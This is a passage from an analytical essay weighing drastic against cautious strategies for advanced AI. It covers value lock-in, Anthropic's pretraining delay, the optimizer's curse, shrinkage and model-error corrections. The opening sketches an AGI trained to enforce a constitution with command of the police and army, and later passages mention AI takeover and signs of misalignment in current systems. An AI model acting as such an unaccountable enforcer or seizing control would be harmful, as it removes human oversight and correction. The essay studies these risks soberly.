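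A government that wanted its constitution to last forever could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can. It could train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give it command of the police and the army. It could keep copies in several places in case someone destroyed one. As the AGI learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

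Leaders could also stay in power by using medicine to avoid death or by having an AI copy of themselves take over. They could design the next generation of minds to approve of the regime, and then they wouldn't need much surveillance. People might choose to fix their own beliefs permanently, for example to prove their loyalty to a religion or a party.

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. If leaders can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, then use those twenty to secure forty, and so on, a brief hold on power becomes permanent. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone can build an everlasting institution.

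Settling space might lock in how the future goes, even without a dictator. If a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever gets it first can keep it indefinitely, so the initial division of the cosmos largely determines its future. That division could come soon after advanced AI, since sending small probes to every reachable galaxy probably takes no more energy than the sun gives off in minutes or hours.

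MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This estimate doesn't directly give a figure for the second condition, because variance can also fall when people rule out terrible futures, which a linear valuer would welcome.

A drastic bet is a lock-in because it hands over control in one irreversible step, but a cautious strategy can lock things in too. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of a paper by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives the example of a world government that could reduce the risk of extinction by bioweapons from 1% to zero, but would entrench authoritarian control and lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth V, declining the world government gives an expected value of 0.99V and accepting it gives 0.95V. A linear valuer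 should therefore decline, even though accepting is the safer choice in the usual sense.

The four conditions give the same kind of limit. With the probabilities above, the chance of surviving with the choice still open is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A safety regime that made survival certain would lower this chance if it reduced the chance of keeping the choice open from 0.7 to less than 0.63. Surveillance powers, a monopoly on advanced AI or a treaty with no exit could easily reduce it that far.

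### What later deciders will want

The third condition has the lowest probability in the example and is also the hardest to be confident about. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether a society with good institutions and superintelligent advisers would aim at the right target. They think widespread agreement on that target is unlikely.

Today's agreement that health, wealth and freedom are good may not last once everyone has plenty of them, because these goods help with almost any goal. Someone who wants the most pleasure and someone who wants the most satisfied preferences would both cure malaria, but they might then build quite different worlds. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to people setting off from one spot in slightly different directions, who are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred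 miles.

AI advisers would help people correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but might not help with motivation. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them alien, and could decline to act on them or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two classical utilitarians would have to agree on what wellbeing is and on which physical structures produce it most efficiently.

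Great wealth might make people more generous, since anyone can spend only so much on comfort. The present evidence for this is weak. Forethought estimates that billionaires' giving equals around 6% of the income their wealth could produce. Someone could also want ever more galaxies for selfish reasons.

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments about convergence and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after further analysis he settled on 5–10%. Much of the hope comes from minorities who aim at the best and bargain with everyone else, so the third condition doesn't require universal agreement. The fourth condition then matters more, because these minorities may still fail if a few people hold all the power, if a majority bans what they value most, or if other groups extort resources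 from them by threatening to create things they find terrible.

The 5–10% estimate covers every future in which civilisation survives, including dictatorships. A common-sense utopia is a much better starting point than the average surviving future, so q could reasonably be higher. But a linear valuer who set q at 0.10 would value the safety-focused option at only 0.14.

The same pessimism also lowers P, the chance that the drastic bet reaches the best feasible future. In the running example, the bet avoids extinction 80% of the time and reaches the best future 70% of the time, so civilisation has an 87.5% chance of the best future if it survives. Someone who thinks that surviving futures are on average worth 5–10% of the best needs to explain why surviving this bet would lead to the best future so often. If it did so only 10% of the time, P would be 0.08. If the chance of dystopia stayed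 at 10% and the lost probability went to futures worth almost nothing, the bet would be worth −0.02.

More generally, if the lost probability always goes to such futures, the two options tie when

P = 0.15 + 0.9q.

| q | P at which the options tie |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.61 | 0.70 |

Doubt about hitting a narrow target therefore favours the bet only if it applies to q and leaves P almost alone.

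A supporter of the bet could argue that the best outcome is whatever the bettor would want after enough reflection. A bettor who seized control with an obedient AI would then not have to persuade anyone, while a cautious person would have to hope that strangers come to share the same values. On this view, P could be high and q close to zero.

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a similar argument for seeking personal power. They imagine someone who has a billionth of the world's power, in a world where people's values never converge, even after reflection. Increasing that power a hundredfold would gain this person about a millionth of the possible value. If many people's values would converge, the future is worth far more to begin with, and a lifetime's work on improving it could plausibly gain more than a millionth. They conclude that people should mostly act as though convergence is possible.

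That reply works for an ordinary person. It is much weaker for governments and leading AI companies, the only actors that could take the drastic bet, because they might multiply their power by far more than a hundred.

Other critics deny that leaving decisions to later people is worth much. They dispute the claim that humanity should survive because it can always choose to end itself later if the future looks bad. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, argues that this option is worth something only in a society both able and willing to change course, and that such a society would rarely face a terrible future in the first place. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, likewise expect most of the bad in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people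 today. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection.

This is a good argument against relying on posterity to prevent disasters, but it is weaker against q, because the option in the running example is to turn a good society into a far better one. If value is linear, a wise and capable society around a single star still has nearly all the possible value left to gain, so the option is valuable in exactly the societies that could use it. But the argument does show that a cautious strategy has to produce a particular kind of society, because q is close to zero in a world that survives under indifferent rulers.

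### Proposals for raising q

MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the long reflection, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what the best society would be before doing anything permanent. In 2026 MacAskill proposed a broader aim, "viatopia", a society on course for a near-best future even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia.

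He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have always done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many arrive at once. A society that doesn't know its final goal can still put itself in a better position to find one, as lost travellers can climb to higher ground and look around. A viatopia would have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, and ways of making decisions that let good arguments win, so it would do well on all four conditions. But nearly everyone already wants abundance and safety, so the idea is informative mainly where it conflicts with other goals, as when a country could gain by settling a question early.

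Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* has more specific proposals, though MacAskill warns that he hasn't vetted them deeply and that many may be mistaken. One is to have major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. The limit could be twenty years or, since AI might bring a great deal of change in a short time, a fixed amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to expire after 19 years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones five years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

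Expiry dates directly address the risk that caution locks in something mediocre. But they help only if whoever is in charge at the deadline respects it, and a government that had reached lock-in escape velocity probably wouldn't.

MacAskill also suggests delaying space settlement, or at least claims to resources in space. Countries could require international approval for such claims, or agree to rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. This would postpone a division of the cosmos that may be permanent, and it would stop one country from turning a brief technical lead into overwhelming material superiority. Since cosmic expansion is so slow, a linear valuer would lose almost nothing from the delay. The more serious problem is that the relevant governments don't expect rapid settlement and so aren't discussing it.

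The most ambitious proposal is to slow the intelligence explosion, when AI systems do the research that improves AI and each advance speeds up the next. Slowing it would delay many irreversible decisions at once. A country with a comfortable lead could slow down on its own, or rivals could agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year. MacAskill describes the choice between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to speed up while the other holds back. He is somewhat hopeful because each side would probably detect cheating by the other, and because leaders who are already powerful have little to gain from upheaval.

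He adds that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. Most governments would agree, but a linear valuer values the two equally and would need another reason to share.

### Danger and rivals during the wait

The total risk of catastrophe grows with each year of waiting. The chance of survival stays above 90% for about 10 years if the risk is 1% a year, about 105 years at 0.1%, and just over 1,000 years at 0.01%. If the long reflection lasted 1,000 years at a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving it would be only 37%, and q would fall to about 0.10 with the other three probabilities unchanged. A long wait therefore makes sense only once the annual risk is very low, and reducing it that far may require advanced AI.

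Competition makes the problem worse, because one developer's caution may just let another go first. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warns that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories say the world still lacks the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to create them.

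A simple sum shows how much this pressure can matter. Suppose a developer thinks things would go well with probability 0.8 if it stays ahead and 0.6 if a rival overtakes it. These figures come from a comment by the forum user RogerDearnaley under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Let s be the chance that a pause lets the rival overtake, and g the amount by which the pause raises the developer's own chance of success. Pausing is better if

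(1 − s)(0.8 + g) + 0.6s > 0.8.

If s is 25%, the pause has to raise the developer's chance of success by nearly 7 percentage points. If s is 50%, it has to raise it by more than 20 points, which is impossible. An agreement that held both sides back would bring s close to zero, and then any improvement would justify a short pause.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In late 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company's chief executive announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), writing that it would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted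 the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more powerful models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay holds up one training run, while the rest of the company's research continues.

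Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

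The figure of 2 to 3 days is good evidence that one company can't give the world much more time by postponing one stage of its work. It is weak evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile, since a hundred engineers might fix a serious weakness in six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrived on almost the same date. To judge this pause, an outsider would need to know how much safer the next model became and how much ground Anthropic lost to its rivals, and the forecast covers neither.

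The pause also did not test the kind of waiting that would raise q substantially. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead. If he is right, a short pause by one company may help mainly by making a long pause by everyone easier to negotiate.

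## Are drastic plans overrated because they were picked for looking best?

A linear valuer who compares acting with waiting has to rely on estimates. In the running example, the drastic bet reaches the best feasible future 70% of the time, but a real government or company would have to estimate that figure from theory, small experiments and guesswork. It would probably also have considered several other plans and chosen the bet because it scored highest. A plan chosen for its high score tends to be worth less than that score, even if nobody who made the estimates was biased.

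The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It matters even to someone who values outcomes linearly, because it concerns a plan's average value.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Smith and Winkler consider someone choosing among several options. Each option has a true value, meaning the expected value the chooser would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real analysis is more limited (they mention a $50,000 consulting project), so its estimate equals the true value plus an error. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so each option's error would average zero if analysts repeated the study many times. An option can still come top because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high, so the winner's estimate is too high on average.

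Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. So

estimate of A − true value of A ≥ estimate of B − true value of B.

B is the same option whatever the errors are, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if errors sometimes make another option look best.

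The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how large the errors are. If all the options have the same true value, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner is overestimated by the following amounts on average, measured in standard deviations of the error:

| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
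| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | about 2 |

The figure for 30 comes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. If estimates of drastic plans have errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best-looking of thirty plans with a true value of zero would have an estimated value of about 0.6, the same as the bet's linear value in the running example.

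The average overestimate is largest when the options have equal true values, because then only the errors separate them. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07. The 2006 paper gave only 0.22 for the one-standard-deviation case, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. The corrected overestimate is larger and shrinks more slowly as the options move apart.

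The curse is weaker when the errors in the estimates are correlated. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser will then pick an overestimated option. If the errors always match, the chance is 50% and the chosen option's estimate is right on average. Two AI strategies whose estimates depend on the same forecast of technical progress would share some of their error and so suffer less from the curse, although an error that affects every part of one plan can still ruin that plan. Correlation among the true values makes the curse worse, because the options then differ less from one another and errors have more influence on which one looks best.

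### When the curse changes the choice

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is expecting too much from the chosen option, which doesn't by itself make the choice wrong. The pseudonymous blogger titotal demonstrates this in *The best cause will disappoint you* with a simulation of 30 charities. Their true effects vary with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 50. The top scorer typically saves about 50 fewer lives per million dollars than estimated, but a donor still does best by choosing it. Someone equally unsure about every AI strategy could likewise keep their ranking and expect less from the top one.

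The ranking itself becomes unreliable when some estimates have larger errors than others. In another simulation, titotal made the errors four times as large for half of the charities, without making those charities better or worse on average. One of these speculative charities ranked first 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the charity with the highest score overall.

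Small differences in error can matter if there are many options. Suppose one option is worth 0.1 and its estimate has an error of 1.0, while 99 others are worth nothing and their estimates have errors of 1.1. The best option has the highest estimate only about 0.7% of the time, so picking at random would select it more often (1% of the time).

Estimates of how well drastic AI plans would turn out probably have unusually large errors, because nobody has ever handed a civilisation over to superintelligent AI. Governments have long experience of licensing dangerous technologies and negotiating treaties, but that experience mostly helps predict the near-term results of caution. The value of the cautious option to a linear valuer depends heavily on q, and any estimate of q may be no more reliable than the estimate for the bet.

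### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what the chooser would have expected before seeing the analysis. If the true values and errors follow bell curves, the corrected value is

posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean).

A variance is the square of a standard deviation. The fraction in brackets is how much weight to give the estimate. It is close to 1 if plans differ a lot and the analysis is precise, and close to 0 if plans differ little and the analysis is poor. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls estimates towards the prior mean.

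Suppose that plans of the relevant kind are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. An analyst then evaluates two of them:

| | Cautious plan | Drastic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 2 | 20 |
| Weight on the estimate | 25 ÷ (25 + 4) = 0.86 | 25 ÷ (25 + 400) = 0.06 |
| Posterior mean | 9.3 | 6.5 |

The drastic plan looked three times as good, but the cautious one has the higher expected value once the analyst accounts for the errors in the estimates. With an error of 20, the drastic plan would need an estimate above 78 to beat the cautious one. With its estimate still at 30, it would need an error below about 11.

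This correction adjusts for errors in the estimate, not for risk. A coin toss that pays 60 or nothing is risky, but if the chooser knows the coin is fair, the mean of 30 needs no correction and a linear valuer should count it in full. Tyler Cowen's game with the second Earth needed no correction either, because he stipulated the 51% chance. In real life, a player would have to estimate that chance, and if it were really 49%, each round would have a mean of only 0.98 Earths.

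Shrinkage removes the curse because a plan's posterior mean is its average true value given the estimates the chooser has seen. This mean already accounts for the chance that a high estimate was due to luck, so if the prior and the error sizes are right, choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean does not lead to disappointment on average.

On these assumptions, the drastic plan in the table still has about a 29% chance of being the better one. Finding out both true values before choosing would be worth about 0.95, or a tenth of the cautious plan's value. Better estimates can be worth far more. In one simulated choice among 30 charities, reducing the error in the estimates from 200 lives to 50 raised the number of lives saved by the top-scoring charity from 85 to 181 per million dollars. A donor with $100 million could have spent up to $53 million on the better research and still saved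 more lives.

We can try the same correction on the running example. Suppose, for illustration, that drastic AI bets have an average linear value of 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the estimate of 0.6 has an error of 0.3. The estimate then gets a weight of 0.31, and the value of the bet falls from 0.6 to 0.25. Lowering P from 0.70 to 0.35, with the chance of dystopia unchanged, would reduce the value by the same amount.

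If q is zero, the safety-focused option is worth 0.05, and the bet is still five times as good. If q is 0.25, the safety-focused option is worth 0.28 at face value, slightly more than the bet. Shrinkage can't move an estimate past the prior mean, so it will never make a linear valuer prefer an option worth less than the average drastic bet. In this example, the curse leads to caution only if a decent future also has a fair chance of becoming a much better one.

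### When a higher estimate is a bad sign

With a fixed prior and a known error size, a higher estimate always gives a higher posterior mean. That may not hold if nobody knows which estimates are reliable. Extreme results come disproportionately from the options most exposed to luck, so the highest scorers can be worse on average than those a little below them. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made this point in a 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*.

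In a small example, half of the available plans are sound and worth 5, and analysts estimate their value with an error of 1. The other half are shaky and worth 4, and their estimates have an error of 2. The chooser sees each plan's estimate but can't tell whether the plan is sound.

| Estimate | Chance that the plan is sound | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 4.55 |
| 5 | 69% | 4.69 |
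| 6 | 67% | 4.67 |
| 7 | 45% | 4.45 |
| 8 | 14% | 4.14 |
| 9 | 2% | 4.02 |

A plan estimated at 9 is worth less on average than one estimated at 4. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found a related paradox in repeated selection, where the survivors' average skill may rise at first and later fall.

Some readers find it odd to assume that reliability varies so much, or reply that evaluators can measure it and adjust. That reply is reasonable for charities tested in randomised trials, but harder to accept for AI strategies, because nobody has a record of how often forecasts of utopia come true. If a company's analysis gave its own plan a 99% chance of reaching the best feasible future, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the analysis.

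### Where the prior comes from

The formula needs a prior mean, a prior variance and an error variance, which the chooser can sometimes get from the estimates themselves. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One is labelled 50, with no error. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the reader generated their errors by rolling two 20-sided dice and taking the difference. Each of these nine boxes actually contains 45 coins, including the one labelled 60, which looks like the obvious choice.

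A careful chooser could have avoided the mistake without opening a box. The nine labels average 48.6, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. The dice alone would produce about 8.2, so the labels are very little evidence that the boxes' contents differ. An estimate of what a box holds should therefore put a weight of only about 0.07 on its label and the rest on the average. This lowers the estimate for the box labelled 60 to 49.4, just below the certain 50.

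Drastic AI strategies don't have nine comparable labels to base a prior on. A former research analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell argued in 2019 that this is normal for the most uncertain causes, where the data for a realistic prior often don't exist, and that it is a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. For example, the estimated benefits of treating light intestinal worm infections came from a study of a place with much heavier infections, and the analyst thought that nobody could extrapolate reliably from one to the other. The analyst recommended comparing several models and relying less on any single calculation.

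GiveWell replied that it had looked for a way to adjust its figures for the optimizer's curse and found nothing promising, so it would keep scrutinising its research. It already makes some corrections of this kind. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Reducing the estimate again for the curse could count the same doubt twice.

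Other readers defended the Bayesian method. They pointed out that anyone can state a prior, that people can hold a weakly supported probability and still be ready to change it, and that judging by intuition doesn't avoid the problem. Someone who picks the plan that feels best is still choosing by noisy impressions. A related result, the satisficer's curse, applies even to someone who accepts an option because its estimate passes a threshold, without looking for the best one.

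Ben-Haim also asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and considers a rule that needs fewer of them. The chooser sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the plan that would still reach it despite the largest error. For a single plan, its robustness is

robustness = (estimate − minimum acceptable value) ÷ size of the error.

If the minimum is 5, the cautious plan in the earlier table scores (10 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2.5 and the drastic plan scores (30 − 5) ÷ 20 = 1.25. If the minimum is 9, the ranking reverses, with the cautious plan at 0.5 and the drastic plan at 1.05. The plans tie at a minimum of about 7.8. Under this rule, people would argue about which minimum is acceptable instead of about priors. A linear valuer has no obvious way to choose a minimum, since every extra unit matters as much as the last.

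The defenders are right that the correction is sound, since it follows from the ordinary rules of probability. Refusing to name a prior in effect gives the estimate a weight of 1. But the former analyst is right that, in practice, two careful people could give an estimate of a drastic plan weights of 0.1 and 0.8, and no available data would show which was closer.

### Are estimates of existential risk overrated too?

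Concern about extinction is one of the main arguments for caution, and the curse may have inflated it. In 2026, a model posted on a forum for effective altruists asked what happens when researchers rank possible causes of human extinction and concentrate on the one at the top. The model has three main assumptions:

- The researchers examine 100 threats.
- The true probabilities follow a power law that starts at one in 10 million, so that only a tenth of threats are ten times as likely as that minimum or more, and only a hundredth are a hundred times as likely.
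- Each estimate is the true probability multiplied by a random factor. About 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth in either direction.

In a typical run, the top threat seems to have about a 1% chance of causing extinction, while its real chance is around one in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of more than 50,000. It falls to about 1,000 with 10 threats instead of 100, and reducing the typical error from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 makes the overestimate roughly 100 times smaller. The model bases the size of the errors on the spread of expert opinion, which can cover several orders of magnitude, and the final figure could be far off in either direction.

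The curse also favoured speculative threats over familiar ones. When half the threats were speculative, with errors of a factor of 100, and half were familiar, with errors of a factor of 10, the top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top familiar one. The familiar one was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. This bias could matter a great deal for comparisons such as Toby Ord's well-known estimates, which put the existential risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear weapons.

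The result depends mostly on the assumed power law. Under it, only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so only about one in a thousand lists of 100 threats would include such a threat. Anyone who accepts this prior will explain away nearly any high estimate. Critics objected that the model almost rules out serious threats and leaves no way for evidence to change anyone's mind. They added that several people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked it against other threats, and that work on current systems has since found signs of misalignment.

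The author had conceded that the power law was the most likely flaw, since nobody has data on how often species like ours go extinct. But the author also answered the point about agreement by arguing that experts who read and recruit one another may share a mistake. In one forecasting tournament, participants who disagreed about existential risk rarely changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The model is a good reason to distrust a probability taken from a ranking of threats, but it is weak evidence about the actual danger from AI.

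Even a large cut in the estimated danger would raise the bet's value less than it might seem. If the 30% chance of extinction or dystopia in the running example went entirely to the best feasible future, the bet's linear value would rise from 0.6 to 1. Cutting P, the 70% chance of that future, by a similar proportion would remove nearly all the bet's value. People have no better way to test forecasts of utopia than forecasts of doom, so someone who dismisses an estimate of doom as a product of the curse can't consistently accept the 70% unchanged.

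When people rank threats, the ones at the top tend to be those whose danger they have overestimated. Ranking plans by expected value has the opposite effect, because a plan whose risk is overestimated drops down the list, so the plans at the top tend to be those whose danger has been underestimated. A company that compared twenty ways of building superintelligent AI and chose the one that looked safest should expect it to be more dangerous than its analysis suggests.

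### How much of the bet survives

Some people will already have made the correction. Suppose someone starts out believing that ambitious plans to remake the world rarely work, and specific evidence then raises their estimate of one plan's chances to 70%. That 70% is already a posterior probability, so it would be a mistake to reduce it again because the plan ranked first. Another person might reach 70% by listing the steps of a favourite plan and giving each a good chance. That person hasn't yet allowed for how plans of this kind usually turn out, or for the plans they rejected along the way.

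The correction may also be small even when someone has yet to make it. The earlier example gave the cautious and drastic plans the same prior, with a standard deviation of 5. But drastic plans might really differ much more from one another than cautious ones do. If the prior mean stays at 5, the estimate at 30 and the error at 20, the result depends on the spread as follows:

| Standard deviation of the prior for drastic plans | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
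|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.06 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 25.0 |

The drastic plan's value exceeds the cautious plan's 9.3 once the standard deviation passes about 9. At a standard deviation of 20, the drastic plan's value is 17.5, nearly twice the cautious plan's, even though it has lost half of its apparent advantage over the prior mean. Lowering the prior mean for drastic plans from 5 to 0 would reduce the 17.5 only to 15.

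A linear valuer has some reason to use a wide prior, because on their view plans that lead to futures of very different sizes differ greatly in value. Someone with a bounded valuation sees smaller differences between good futures and should usually use a narrower prior. The linear valuer, who already found the drastic plan more attractive, can therefore discount the same estimate less, even when its error relative to the scale is the same.

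## What if every part of a plan rests on the same mistaken assumption?

Shrinkage corrects for errors that make one plan look too good and another too bad. It helps less when a whole calculation rests on a false assumption, because people who accept the assumption won't count it as a source of error. Lord Kelvin, for example, used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside, and more precise temperature readings would not have revealed the mistake.

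### The chance that the model is wrong

Kelvin's estimate is one of several historical failures in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of an event if the calculation is sound. Write X for the event and A for the argument being sound. The probability of X is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

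where P(X | A) means the probability of X given A.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance of a flaw.

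Ord and colleagues were writing about particle colliders. A safety analysis for one at Brookhaven, in New York State, took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give the whole argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument, although the estimated risk was still tiny after they fixed it.

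The same formula applies to the drastic bet. Suppose that the bet reaches the best feasible future with probability 0.70 if the model behind it is right, but only 0.05 if the model is wrong. If c is someone's credence in the model, then

P = 0.70c + 0.05(1 − c).

| Credence in the model | P | Linear value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.34 |
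| 50% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.15 | 0.05 |

If q is zero, the safety-focused option is worth 0.05, so a linear valuer prefers safety only if their credence in the model is about 15% or lower. Few people who had worked on a plan would trust it that little. If q is 0.25, a credence of 50% is low enough to prefer safety.

If a plan depends on 30 independent assumptions, each 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is only 55%, so a credence of 50% or 60% can be reasonable. Ord and colleagues say that their correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, and might change 10% to 10.001%. But they were thinking of arguments that are very probably sound, and nobody has a model of superintelligent AI that deserves such confidence.

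The figure of 0.05 needs more defence. Allowing for model error pulls extreme estimates towards the middle, but a moderate estimate such as 0.70 could be too low as easily as too high. We can expect a fall here because the best feasible future is a narrow target, and a plan built on a false picture of the world is unlikely to hit it by luck. Such a plan could also make dystopia more likely. If the chance of dystopia is 10% when the model is right and 30% when it is wrong, a 60% credence in the model gives the bet a value of 0.26, slightly less than the safety-focused option's 0.28 when q is 0.25.

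This correction overlaps with shrinkage, so someone who has already discounted the bet for errors in its estimate should not apply both in full. The figure for q also depends on a model. For instance, if good institutions can't survive the arrival of advanced AI, q could be far below 0.25. A cautious strategy at least gives people time to discover such a mistake before they do anything irreversible.

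A second argument for the same conclusion helps if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. When physicists assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider could make a dangerous black hole, they first argued that any black hole would evaporate. They then argued that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, and finally that dangerous stable ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases where the previous one fails. If two arguments for the drastic bet each had a 40% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, both would be flawed only 16% of the time. If one sound argument is enough to justify the 0.70, P would then be about 0.60. If both arguments depended on the same assumption, P would stay at 0.44.

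### Why agreement can be weak evidence

Suppose that n analysts estimate the value of a plan, that each estimate has an error with variance s², and that the correlation between any two errors is r. The variance of their average has n terms of size s² and n(n − 1) terms of size rs², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding analysts shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first. If r is 0.6, no number of analysts can reduce the variance by more than 40%.

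This does not make the bet worse on average by itself. It matters to a linear valuer because a noisier average deserves less weight against the prior. In the earlier example, shrinkage cut a single estimate of 0.6 to 0.25. With the same prior and the same size of error, several analysts whose estimates average 0.6 would justify these values:

| Number of analysts | Independent errors | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.9 |
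|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Estimates from ten analysts would reverse most of the correction if the analysts were independent, but very little of it if they had learned the subject from the same books and colleagues, because they could then share the same mistaken assumption.

Nobody has measured r for people who write AI strategies, but researchers have measured it for language models, which a company might well use to check its plans. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 fairly small open models on 529 questions asking for a rough numerical estimate. Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, and those of two different models about 0.59. Thirty answers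 from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models about 1.65. When copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93% but their shared error stayed the same, so someone who saw only the final answers could have mistaken agreement for accuracy.

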